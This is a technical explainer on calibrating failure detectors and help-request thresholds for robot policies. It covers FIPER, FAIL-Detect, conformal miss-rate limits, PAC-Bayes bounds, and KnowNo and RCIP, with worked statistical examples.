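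### FIPER's results

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports tests on three simulated tasks, with 50 calibration runs each, and two real tasks, with ten each. To cause more failures, the researchers changed object sizes, object positions or the way a rope was twisted. The results below are averages over ten values of α, from 1% to 10%.

| Task | Test runs | Runs that succeeded | Sensitivity | Specificity |
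|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks into boxes (simulated) | 400 | 65% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 42% | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 300 | 35% | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.93 |

FIPER had an average balanced accuracy of 0.78. The best of the four existing detectors scored 0.69, and STAC, which measures how much a robot's successive plans conflict, scored 0.68. FIPER also raised alarms earlier than either detector, on average 30% of the way through the maximum run length. Its clearest lead was on the pretzel task, where it scored 0.85 and the best existing detector scored 0.67, but that test had only 20 runs. On each of the three simulated tasks, at least one existing detector matched or slightly beat FIPER, though none did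 well on all three.

The researchers chose each detector's window length and threshold type by its performance on these same tasks, so all the scores are probably somewhat optimistic. For FIPER they chose the pointwise threshold, which has no guarantee. The next table compares it with the two thresholds that do have one. Alarm times are shares of the maximum run length.

| Rule | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average alarm time |
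|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | pointwise | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Both | band over time | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Both | constant | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Either | pointwise | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Either | band over time | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Either | constant | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

With pointwise thresholds, "either" caught every failure but interrupted 95% of the successful runs, usually almost as soon as they began. "Both" caught 91% of failures and interrupted 35% of successes. Suppose 20 runs in 100 would fail. "Both" would then produce about 46 requests and catch 18.2 failures, while "either" would produce 96 requests and catch all 20. Each additional failure that "either" caught would take about 28 more requests. With the costs from the first section, where a request costs 2 and a person prevents a failure worth 100 in 80% of cases, those requests would cost about 55 and save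 80. "Either" would be worth using, although it would hardly differ from having a person attend every run. If a failure cost 50, the saving would be 40 and "both" would be better.

Even the thresholds with a guarantee exceeded their limits. Under the "both" rule, the band interrupted 16% of successes and the constant threshold 13%, although α was never above 10%. The researchers attribute this to the changed objects and positions, which made the test runs unlike the calibration runs. They had also trained and calibrated the unfamiliarity score on the same successful runs, which the split is supposed to prevent. On the real tasks, ten calibration runs could not support a limit below 9.1%, so 10% was the only one of the ten α values for which a finite threshold carried the guarantee.

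### What the limit leaves out

Calibrating on successful runs limits the share of those runs that the detector interrupts, but does not guarantee what share of failures it catches. The surgical study shows how much these two shares can differ. Each score in this table has a threshold calibrated on 19 successful runs per task, with the same 5% limit on false alarms.

| Score | Successes interrupted | Failures caught |
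|---|---|---|
| Unlikely image change, wrist camera | 2.5% | 95.6% |
| Unlikely image change, fixed camera | 0% | 46.2% |
| Change in disagreement among three policies | 2.5% | 32.2% |
| Uncertainty of the image prediction, wrist camera | 0% | 4.1% |

All four scores stayed within the false-alarm limit, but the last one missed 307 of 320 failures, and the disagreement score missed more than two thirds. Many of the failures involved a slipping object, a frozen camera image or a robot that did not move as commanded. Policies can agree on an action in all of these situations.

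The limit on false alarms also doesn't fix the number of requests. As with ASkDAgger, that number depends on how often the robot fails. The table below shows this for two detectors that both interrupt 5% of successful runs but differ in sensitivity, S.

| Failures per 100 runs | False alarms | Requests, S = 95% | Requests, S = 45% | Missed, S = 95% | Missed, S = 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
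| 10 | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 41.0 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 77.0 | 37.0 | 4.0 | 44.0 |

Between the first and last rows, the better detector's requests for help rise elevenfold while its false alarms fall. ThriftyDAgger would have kept the request rate constant. A threshold calibrated on successes lets requests rise as the robot fails more often, which is safer but harder to staff. An operator who looked only at workload would prefer the detector that misses more than half the failures. An operator who knows the share f of runs that would fail without help can plan for the heaviest workload, when the detector catches every failure and false alarms reach the limit α. The request rate is then f + α(1 − f), or 14.5 requests per 100 runs if 10 would fail and the limit is 5%.

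The limit is difficult to check once the system is in use, because when a person steps in after an alarm, nobody finds out whether the robot would have succeeded alone. To check it, the operator would have to leave some alarms unanswered, which is reasonable only where failures have minor consequences.

Calibrating only on successes can also waste data. A policy that succeeds in 35% of runs needs about 54 attempts to produce 19 successes. The method discards the other 35 attempts, all failures, even though engineers could use them to estimate sensitivity or, as the next section explains, to limit misses directly.

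### FAIL-Detect in changed surroundings

Before FIPER, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of time-varying band in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025). Their system, FAIL-Detect, can use many scores. The most consistent one comes from a network trained to convert familiar observations into ordinary random noise. An observation that converts into unusually large values is unlike the training data. This score was the best existing detector in FIPER's comparison.

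FAIL-Detect reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76% on four simulated tasks and 74% on two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. These averages use whichever score did best in each case, so an engineer who has to choose a score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues did not test ensembles, citing the computation they require and earlier work in which another score did better.

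In simulation, thresholds calibrated on ordinary runs still worked after the researchers moved a camera up by 10 cm partway through a run. On the real robot, they often failed. When the towel started out crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, or had a colour absent from the training data, most scores flagged nearly every run, and specificity sometimes fell close to zero. The robot did complete some of these runs, but slowly and with jerky movements. Xu and colleagues suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures, in which case the alarms would be correct. The false-alarm limit therefore depends on how strictly engineers define success.

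FIPER also tests calibration on successful runs from each changed setting, which improved the results on the real robot. This restores exchangeability, but it requires collecting successful runs in conditions where the robot seldom succeeds.

### Tasks outside the calibration set

Unseen tasks raise a similar problem for vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and can attempt many tasks. *SAFE* (2025) introduced a detector that uses the policy's internal features and learns from both successes and failures on several tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also uses failures, but its detector learns to find the moments in a failed run that look most like failure instead of labelling every step as bad. Both detectors set their thresholds with a band calibrated on successes. The false-alarm limit is the same as for a detector trained without failures,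 but training on failures may help the score better separate failures from successes.

The *Hide-and-Seek* researchers compared the balanced accuracy of several detectors on tasks included in training and on tasks they had left out.

| Policy and test | Detector | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | Hide-and-Seek | 85% | 83% |
| | SAFE | 82% | 78% |
| | FAIL-Detect's noise score, adapted | 66% | 55% |
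| π0, LIBERO | Hide-and-Seek | 89% | 89% |
| | SAFE | 87% | 80% |
| | FAIL-Detect's noise score, adapted | 79% | 68% |
| π0.5, VLABench | Hide-and-Seek | 86% | 71% |
| | SAFE | 79% | 64% |
| | FAIL-Detect's noise score, adapted | 62% | 67% |

Training on failures carried over well to new tasks in LIBERO, but less well in VLABench. However, balanced accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so these results don't show whether false alarms stayed within the limit on unseen tasks. The limits were also loose, at 15%, 20% and 25%. At 20%, a robot that succeeds 1,000 times a day could interrupt its operators unnecessarily 200 times a day.

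*FailureSpot* (2026) calibrates its band on successful runs of three tasks and applies it to seven others. The false-alarm limit is not guaranteed for those seven, because their runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. If a new task normally produces higher scores, every successful run of it could trigger an alarm. *SAFECAST*, which extends SAFE, addresses the wider problem of conditions that change after deployment.

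Even when every task appears in the calibration set, a false-alarm limit on the pooled runs constrains only the average rate across tasks. If ten tasks are equally common among successful runs, a 5% limit allows one task to have false alarms in half its successful runs as long as the other nine have none. Staff assigned to that task would see ten times the false-alarm rate they had planned for.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses constant thresholds because run lengths vary too much for a time-varying band. Its detector raises an alarm when either of two scores is too high: the distance between the policy's internal features and those in its training data, or the conflict between successive plans. The conflict score was generally more accurate, but the feature score often gave earlier warnings. If each threshold limits the false-alarm rate to α, combining them this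 way again guarantees only a limit of 2α. Seligmann and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantee, and they warn that the detector can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

Setting a separate threshold for each task avoids the averaging problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* calibrates its velocity disagreement score this way, using 20 successful runs per simulated task and ten per real task. At 20 runs per task, a policy that performs 50 tasks would require 1,000 successful runs, including 20 from each task at which it usually fails.

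## Calibrating on held-out failures to limit misses

Conformal prediction can also limit missed failures if engineers calibrate the threshold on failed runs instead of successful ones. Few failure detectors for robots use it this way. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists four recent detectors, including SAFE and FailureSpot, that all guarantee a limit on false alarms but not on misses.

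### Ranking known failures

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, set the threshold from situations known to be unsafe. Suppose engineers have n failed runs and record the highest score that each one reached while a person could still have helped. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and choose a limit ε on the share of failures missed. The threshold is the score at position

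k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The robot asks for help at any score equal to or above the threshold. By the rank argument behind FIPER's thresholds, a new failure that is exchangeable with the known ones scores below the threshold with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is at most ε.

With 39 failures and a 5% limit, k is 2 and the threshold is the second-lowest failure score. If k is 0, the robot has to ask every time. The four failures in the first section's table scored 0.15, 0.45, 0.80 and 1.10. With only four failures, k is 0 for any limit below 20%. Even a 20% limit puts the threshold at 0.15, which would interrupt three of the six successful runs.

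Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the moment an annotator marked as its start. If scores from after that moment were included, an alarm that sounded once the object was on the floor would count as a catch, and the threshold would be set too high.

The rule ignores successful runs, so the calibration data can contain a much larger share of failures than normal operation does. Luo and colleagues confirmed this when they deleted safe examples from their data and the results barely changed. Engineers can therefore look for failures on purpose, as long as the mix of failure types matches what the robot will meet in use.

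### What each limit cost in false alarms

Luo and colleagues first tested the method on a warning system for drivers. An existing model predicted where nearby road users would go, and the system warned the driver if the predicted distance was too small. A situation counted as unsafe if another road user actually came too close. Distances were weighted so that objects ahead counted as closer than objects to the side. The recordings came from 952 scenes in Boston and Singapore and about 16,000 scenes in a second dataset. They used one trajectory per scene because trajectories from the same scene are correlated.

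With only 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the average miss rate over 100 random data splits stayed within the guaranteed limit. On the Boston and Singapore scenes, false alarms occurred in well under 1% of safe situations.

The second test used a network that predicts whether a robot gripper will pick up an object. The table shows how many false alarms each limit produced in that test and in a study of fire alarms, *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026). The study applied the same ranking rule to two image detectors and three ways of scoring an image.

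| Task | Limit on misses | False alarms among safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 10% | 4% |
| Grasping | 5% | 11% |
| Fire and smoke | 10% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fire and smoke | 5% | 1.2% to 3.0% |
| Fire and smoke | 1% | 6.7% to 21.9% |

If 100 of 1,000 grasps would fail, the 10% limit produces 126 requests and catches 90 failures, while the 5% limit produces 194 requests and catches 95. Each additional failure caught takes about 14 more requests. With the first section's costs, the 68 extra requests cost 136 and save 400, so the stricter limit is worthwhile. It would not be if a failure cost less than about 34.

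False alarms rise steeply when the limit on misses is strict, because the detector scores a few failures as entirely normal. Some fires that Sandireddy's detectors missed scored exactly zero, so only an alarm on every image would have caught them.

Calibration also removed a large difference in miss rates between the two fire detectors. With the usual fixed threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images showing fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%, which a user could not have known without labelled examples.

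### 19 failures or 59

Engineers need at least 19 failures to limit the average miss rate to 5%, since 1/(19 + 1) is 5%. Luo and colleagues recommend about 30, partly because their version of the proof is slightly looser. They also proved that with n failures and a miss-rate limit of ε, any rule based only on the ranking of scores must raise false alarms in at least 1 − (n + 1)ε of safe cases. With nine failures and a 5% limit, the rule must raise false alarms in at least half of safe cases, even if the score separates safe and unsafe cases perfectly.

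This limit is only an average over possible calibration sets, like the surgical study's limit on false alarms. Suppose 100 factories each record 19 failures of the same kind of robot and set the threshold at the lowest score among their own failures. By the surgical study's calculation, about 38 of them will miss more than 5% of failures, and a factory cannot tell from its 19 failures whether it is one of them.

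To limit how many factories miss more than 5% of failures, engineers can use a guarantee with a stated confidence level. Suppose each factory records 59 failures and sets its threshold at the lowest score among them. Its miss rate exceeds 5% only if none of the 59 is among the lowest-scoring 5% of possible failures, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. About 95 of the 100 factories will therefore miss at most 5%. The same calculation applies to a threshold chosen in advance. If it catches 59 out of 59 new failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5%. Catching 30 out of 30 is not enough, because a threshold that misses 5% of failures would do that 21% of the time.

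| Guarantee for a 5% limit | Failures needed | Runs if 10% fail | Runs if 2% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average over calibration sets | 19 | 190 | 950 |
| With 95% confidence, no failure missed | 59 | 590 | 2,950 |
| With 95% confidence, one failure missed | 93 | 930 | 4,650 |

The run counts are averages, so nearly half of all attempts to collect 59 failures in 590 runs would fall short. The stronger guarantee also leads to more requests for help, because the lowest of 59 scores is usually lower than the lowest of 19. Using that lower score brings the average miss rate down to about 1.7%.

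Luo and colleagues argue that the average guarantee suits individual drivers, who will rarely face more than one collision. They acknowledge that it may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, because the system's misses can be correlated. If the fleet also uses a single threshold, setting it too high affects every vehicle.

Their data suggest that this could matter. At a limit of 6%, miss rates varied between random splits with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the limit. They describe this variation as very low, citing the equivalent variance of 0.0014. Some of the variation comes from the small number of unsafe cases in each test.

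The general formula used for comparison makes the stronger guarantee look more demanding than it is. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, the formula would require about 600 failures, even if the threshold missed none of them. The exact calculation requires 59, about three times as many as the average guarantee.

### A guarantee for a trained predictor

The calculation for 59 failures covers one threshold on a fixed score. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, wanted a guarantee with stated confidence for an entire neural network that predicts failures from camera images. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The method trains a probability distribution over networks, in which each weight has a mean and a spread:

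1. Engineers train a first distribution, called the prior, on one set of simulated environments.
2. They adjust it on a second set of N environments to get the final distribution, called the posterior.
3. They measure the posterior's average error on the second set and add a penalty:

√((KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N))

KL measures how far the second round of training moved the distribution, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The penalty is needed because the same environments are used both to train the network and to measure its error. A network that fitted them too closely would have a low measured error but a high KL.

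With δ at 5%, the penalty is 7.6 percentage points for 590 runs and 2.0 for 10,000, even if the KL divergence is zero. PAC-Bayes therefore needs far more data than a single threshold does, and Farid and colleagues generated it in simulation. They used 20,000 environments for a drone that flies between obstacles and 10,000 for a robot arm that picks up mugs, with half of each set used in each round of training.

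The drone takes about half a second to stop, so the network had to predict a crash at least that far ahead. In the harder drone setting, some obstacles were hidden behind others. The mug experiments used three policies of different quality. The errors in the table include both missed failures and false alarms.

| Setting | Runs that fail (simulation) | Bound on errors | Errors in simulation | Errors on real robot |
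|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Mugs, weakest policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The middle mug policy's real error rate was 13.3%, slightly above its bound, but one error in 30 trials changes the rate by 3.3 points. The real drone would have crashed in 11 of its 30 trials, and the network predicted all 11. The researchers checked whether an alarm was correct by repeating the flight without the predictor.

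A bound on total errors can be low even when a predictor misses many failures. With the best mug policy, a predictor that never raised an alarm would miss every failure but be wrong only 12.4% of the time. Farid and colleagues therefore derived a second bound that weights misses and false alarms separately, so engineers can bound the miss rate on its own. In simulation, the measured rates closely followed these bounds.

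Farid and colleagues also tested conformal prediction on a simple artificial problem with a 5% limit on misses. The average miss rate met the limit, but many individual predictors exceeded it. They describe reducing the share of these bad predictors as non-trivial. For a threshold on a fixed score, however, engineers only have to choose a lower position in the ranking, as in the rule with 59 failures. Sandireddy mentions an existing algorithm that does this and notes that it needs more data. PAC-Bayes is more useful when engineers want the guarantee to cover the predictor's training as well.

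### Failures supplied by a person who stops the robot

A person can supply examples of failure by stopping the robot before any damage occurs. HG-DAgger sets its threshold from the average doubt at such moments. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) ranks the stops instead, which makes it possible to limit the share of failures missed.

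Their system works as follows:

1. A person watches runs, usually in simulation, and stops any that look unsafe. The system stores the last state of each stopped run.
2. It scores any new state by the squared distance to the nearest stored stop minus the squared distance to the nearest state from a safe run. A low score means danger.
3. It scores each of the N stored stops in the same way, using only the other stops. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉.
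4. In use, it raises an alert when the score is at or below the threshold.

Feldman and colleagues proved that step 3 keeps the average miss rate at or below ε even though every stop is used both to define the score and to calibrate it. With only 25 stops, this is an advantage over methods that must set some aside. The guarantee covers whole runs because a run that the person would stop ends in a state like the stored ones, and an alert in that state or any earlier one counts as a catch.

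The alert may therefore come only at the moment the person would have stopped the robot. To leave time for a response, the person can stop runs early, or engineers can store the state from several steps before each stop.

In one test, a simulated quadcopter used camera images to fly through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 runs and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. The researchers calibrated the system on 30 of the stopped runs and 100 safe runs, repeating this over 20 random splits. The average rate of missed failures stayed below every limit they tried. In another test, with 25 stopped runs per calibration set, the method produced about as few false alarms as a well-tuned random forest and fewer than the other standard classifiers.

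If a share β of runs would become unsafe and the alert misses at most a share ε of those, then at most εβ of all runs become unsafe without an alert. Feldman and colleagues used this to choose ε for a quadcopter in a room with a table, a ladder and a gate. The person had stopped 52 of 100 simulated flights, so setting ε to 9.6% should leave about 5% of flights unsafe and without an alert. On each alert, the quadcopter switched to a backup controller that steered it towards an earlier safe flight. In 30 real flights, it stayed higher above the table and flew around the ladder instead of through it.

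An alert prevents a failure only if the response works. In 50 simulated flights with a 10% limit on missed failures, the backup controller cut the collision rate from 52% to 14%. Missed alerts alone should have caused collisions in at most about 5% of flights.

The guarantee also depends on the person's judgement. If a distracted observer stops runs too late, the system learns to raise alerts too late, as with HG-DAgger. To check whether two observers agree, Feldman and colleagues suggest calibrating a threshold on each person's stops and testing it on the other's. If the observers disagree, the system can raise an alert whenever either threshold is crossed, though this produces more false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) likewise warns that if a run in which the robot damaged a box is labelled a success, the detector may ignore similar damage later.

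### Staged failures, near misses and new failures

Collecting failures can be expensive or dangerous, and it takes longer as the robot improves. Some engineers collect them anyway for testing. The surgical study used its 320 failed runs, some of them induced, only to measure how many failures its thresholds caught. It could have used some of those runs to set a limit on misses.

Simulation makes failures easy to collect, but the guarantee then applies to simulated failures. Farid and colleagues reduced the difference between simulation and reality by building their drone simulation from recorded flights of the real drone and adding noise to the simulated camera images of the mugs. Their real tests agree with the bounds but include too few crashes to rule out a moderate difference. A system that missed 20% of crashes would still have a 9% chance of predicting all 11 in those tests.

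Engineers can also stage failures on the real robot. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice. A learned model predicts the probability that the next movement will cause a spill, and the robot stops if it reaches a threshold. They had the robot spill rice 50 times and used those spills to set the threshold to limit misses to 12%. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, the robot spilled in seven, or 14%, which is consistent with the limit. But the same pouring policy caused the spills in both calibration and testing, so the result does not show how well the threshold would catch accidental spills with other causes.

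Near misses are safer to collect than accidents, and Luo and colleagues relied on them in their driving tests. However, limiting the share of near misses that go undetected does not guarantee the same limit for crashes. If 1,000 near misses include 20 crashes, a 5% limit allows 50 to go undetected, and all 20 crashes could be among them. To apply the limit to crashes, engineers would have to show that crashes score at least as high as other near misses.

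New kinds of failure are the most serious gap. Suppose 10% of future failures are of a kind missing from the calibration set, and the system misses all of them. With a 5% limit on the rest, the total miss rate can reach

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%

Feldman and colleagues tested this by varying where a simulated quadcopter started, to change which obstacles it tended to hit. When the calibration set contained no collisions with one group of obstacles, the miss rate rose sharply as those collisions became more common in testing. When those collisions made up a quarter of the calibration set, the miss rate stayed near the 5% limit whatever their share in testing. Calibration sets therefore need examples of every kind of failure, though not necessarily in exactly the same proportions as in testing.

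Even a kind of failure that is in the data can have a high miss rate. With misses limited to 5% across all fires, Sandireddy's detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke. Images with both smoke and flames were so easy to detect that they brought the average miss rate down. This is a problem for an early warning system, because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire.

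A separate threshold for each kind of failure would avoid this, but each would need its own 19 or 59 examples. *SAFECAST* instead adds runs with altered images or instructions to the calibration data. This improves detection in changed conditions but does not restore the formal guarantee.

### A useless score can meet the limit

When Luo and colleagues replaced the grasping network's score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit because the system raised an alarm in 90% to 95% of the grasps that would have succeeded. With a random score, a threshold that catches 95% of failures must also interrupt about 95% of successes. In the example with 1,000 grasps and the same 5% limit on misses, the random score would produce about 950 requests, compared with 194 for the trained score.

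The rice experiment shows the same effect with a score that is weak but not random. A camera cannot see into the opaque bottle, so a model that used only the camera often gave a low probability to movements that then caused a spill. Meeting the 12% limit required a threshold of 2% spill probability for this model, compared with 24% for a version that also used a touch sensor on the gripper. Both versions spilled from a full bottle in 14% of trials, but when the bottle was empty, the camera-only version stopped needlessly in 82% of trials and the version with touch in 40%. If half the bottles were full and each stop called a person, 100 pours would produce 84 requests with the camera alone and 63 with the touch sensor added.

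Before deployment, engineers can estimate the staff's workload by applying the chosen threshold to successful runs, which are easier to collect than failures. If the threshold produces more requests than the staff can answer, the engineers can add people, accept a higher miss rate or find a better score. Collecting more failures for calibration would help only if the threshold is low because the calibration set has too few.

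## Risk-calibrated interaction: limiting errors and requests together

A threshold calibrated on failures limits how many the robot misses, but the robot can still send people any number of requests. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) limits both. Its method, Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), tries a list of settings on held-out cases. It keeps those for which the data show, with a stated confidence, that errors and requests both stay within the operator's limits, though sometimes none qualify.

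### KnowNo: asking when several options remain

RCIP builds on KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) for robots that plan with a large language model. Suppose a user tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". These five options form a multiple-choice question, and the model gives each one a probability of being the right answer. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. If one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose.

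Raising the threshold leaves fewer options, which means fewer requests and more errors. Raising a threshold on disagreement among several policies also reduces requests and increases errors, though here all the options come from one model.

Split conformal prediction sets the threshold from 400 calibration scenarios in which a person has marked the right option. With a target of 85%, the remaining options include the right one in at least 85% of new scenarios, so the robot completes at least 85% of tasks if people answer correctly and it can carry out the chosen step. Ren and colleagues set the threshold cautiously enough for this to hold with 99% confidence over the choice of calibration set. For tasks with several steps, they score a whole run by the lowest probability given to any of its right steps.

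If the model's probabilities are accurate, KnowNo minimises the average number of options that remain. It does not limit requests, which the robot makes whenever more than one option remains. If four situations leave 1, 1, 1 and 5 options, the average is 2 and the robot asks once. If they leave 2, 2, 2 and 1, the average falls to 1.75, but the robot asks three times.

The number of requests can therefore be high. When sorting toy food with a real robot arm, KnowNo completed 74% of tasks against a target of 75%, but asked for help in 92% of runs. On a kitchen task, switching to a language model that was worse at answering multiple-choice questions raised the request rate from 67% to 86%. Planning success stayed above its 85% target because human help made up for the weaker model.

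### From intents to actions

RCIP starts from a fixed list of things the person might want, which Lidard and colleagues call intents. In one task, a robot sorts objects into bins that a person has partly filled. A carrot might belong with the vegetables or with the orange objects. A predictor gives each intent a probability, and a planner works out the best action for each one. RCIP adds up the probabilities of all intents that lead to the same action and keeps the actions whose total reaches a threshold λ. If "vegetables" and "produce" both mean the white bin, the robot does not request help just because it is unsure which of the two the person has in mind.

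As in KnowNo, the robot acts if one action remains and asks for help if several remain. If none remains, it stops and the task counts as a failure.

RCIP also adjusts a second setting, the temperature θ, which controls how sharply the probabilities favour the leading option. If the predictor gives option i a raw score zᵢ, the option's probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/θ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/θ)

Adjusting the temperature can remove false alarms that adjusting the threshold alone cannot. Suppose the right option in situation A has a raw score of 2 and the four wrong ones have 0, while in situation B the right option has 0 and the four wrong ones have 1. At θ = 1, the right option in B has a probability of 0.084 and each wrong option in A has 0.088. Any threshold low enough to keep the right option in B also keeps every wrong option in A, so the robot asks in both situations. At θ = 0.5, the right option in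 B has a probability of 0.033 and each wrong option in A has 0.017. A threshold of 0.025 then keeps one option in A and all five in B, so the robot asks only in B, where it would otherwise have been wrong.

### Learn then Test

To choose λ and θ, Lidard and colleagues use a procedure from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*:

1. Engineers list N candidate settings before they look at the calibration data.
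2. For each setting, they count the errors and the requests in n calibration cases.
3. They compute a p-value for each count. If the limit is α and the count is k, the p-value is the probability of seeing k or fewer in n cases when the true rate is exactly α.
4. They take the larger of the two p-values, because the setting has to meet both limits.
5. They keep the setting if that p-value is at most δ/N, where δ is the accepted probability of keeping any setting that breaks a limit.

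Suppose an operator wants at most 10% errors and at most 30% requests, with δ = 5%, and tries three thresholds on 200 cases. The cutoff is 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

| Threshold λ | Errors | p-value | Requests | p-value | Larger p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 (2%) | below 0.001 | 70 (35%) | 0.95 | 0.95 | rejected |
| 0.2 | 9 (4.5%) | 0.004 | 44 (22%) | 0.007 | 0.007 | kept |
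| 0.3 | 15 (7.5%) | 0.14 | 24 (12%) | below 0.001 | 0.14 | rejected |

The 0.3 setting has the fewest requests and an observed error rate below the 10% limit, but its true error rate could still exceed the limit. A setting with a true error rate of 10% would produce 15 or fewer errors in 200 cases about 14% of the time, so the observed rates alone are not enough to justify choosing 0.3.

Dividing δ by N corrects for the number of tests. If an engineer tried 100 bad settings and each had a 5% chance of looking good, about five would pass by luck. The correction also makes each test harder to pass as the list of candidates grows. With ten candidates, the cutoff would be 0.005, and the threshold of 0.2 would fail too.

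Lidard and colleagues tried 2,000 thresholds at each of five temperatures with δ = 1%, for which this correction would give a cutoff of one in a million. They instead used fixed-sequence testing, in which engineers order the candidates beforehand, test each one at the full level δ regardless of how many there are, and stop at the first failure.

With two limits, however, the settings that pass tend to lie in the middle of the order, because low thresholds cause too many requests and high ones too many errors. In the example, a search from either end would stop at its first step. RCIP therefore starts the search at several points and divides δ by the number of starting points.

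### What the guarantee covers

For tasks with a single decision, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration cases, every setting that passes has a true error rate of at most α₁ and a true request rate of at most α₂ on new cases from the same distribution. In the example, the operator can be 95% confident that a threshold of 0.2 keeps errors to at most 10% and requests to at most 30%. If several settings pass, the operator can pick the one with the fewest requests in the calibration data without weakening the guarantee.

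An error here means the best action is missing from the set. The robot still takes the right action in some of these cases, because it sends a request to a person and does what they say they want. The error limit is therefore somewhat cautious.

In tasks with several steps, the request limit loosens from α₂ to α₁ + α₂, where α₁ is the error limit. The calibration runs assume that every earlier action was right, so they don't measure how often the robot asks for help after a mistake. Mistakes happen in at most a share α₁ of runs, and in the worst case all of those runs contain a request. With limits of 15% for errors and 30% for requests, up to 45% of runs could include a request. To hold requests to 30%, engineers have to test them against a limit of 15%. If the error limit is as large as the request limit, this adjustment leaves no allowance for requests.

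The guarantee also assumes that the robot carries out its chosen action correctly. When two robot arms sorted objects together, RCIP planned correctly in 75% of cases, but the arms completed only 67% of the 30 cases that the researchers ran.

### When no setting passes

Lidard and colleagues varied the limits on errors and requests in one simulated task. As the limits tightened, fewer settings were valid, until none were. When no setting is valid, the budget, the score or the data is inadequate, and engineers can often tell which.

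The budget may be too small for any score. If the robot is right alone in a share q of runs, a request can correct at most one run, so

request rate ≥ 1 − q − α₁

A robot that is right in 59% of runs and has an error limit of 15% must ask for help in at least 26% of them, even if it asks only when it would have been wrong. Collecting more calibration cases cannot make a 20% request budget achievable, so engineers have to improve the robot or relax one of the two limits.

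A weak score raises the necessary request rate far above this minimum. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested four scores for detecting faulty machines by sound. Given one faulty and one healthy machine, these scores ranked the faulty one higher only 60% to 65% of the time. With error limits of up to 20%, every procedure that offered a guarantee left almost all cases to a person.

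If a setting's observed rates are below both limits but its p-values are too large, there may be too little data. A single candidate needs 45 cases without an error for a 5% limit and δ = 10%, by the same calculation that gave 59 failures in the previous section. Zhou and Wang calculate that with 200 candidates the number rises to 149, or to 1,520 with Hoeffding's inequality, a looser formula for the p-value.

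### Help rates in the experiments

Lidard and colleagues calibrated on 400 cases per task with δ = 1%. In the hallway task, two simulated cars cross a room in opposite directions through five narrow hallways, and the robot car can ask which one the other driver will take. In the household task, a robot moves around a simulated home without getting in a person's way. The two sorting tasks used real robot arms, with GPT-4V, a model that interprets images, as the predictor.

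| Task | Error limit | Success without help | RCIP success | RCIP runs with a request | KnowNo success | KnowNo runs with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallways | 15% | 59% | 86% | 27% | 87% | 58% |
| Household | 15% | 61% | 86% | 0% | 88% | 58% |
| Sorting into three bins | 25% | 58% | 76% | 87% | 75% | 98% |
| Sorting with two arms | 25% | 40% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 93% |

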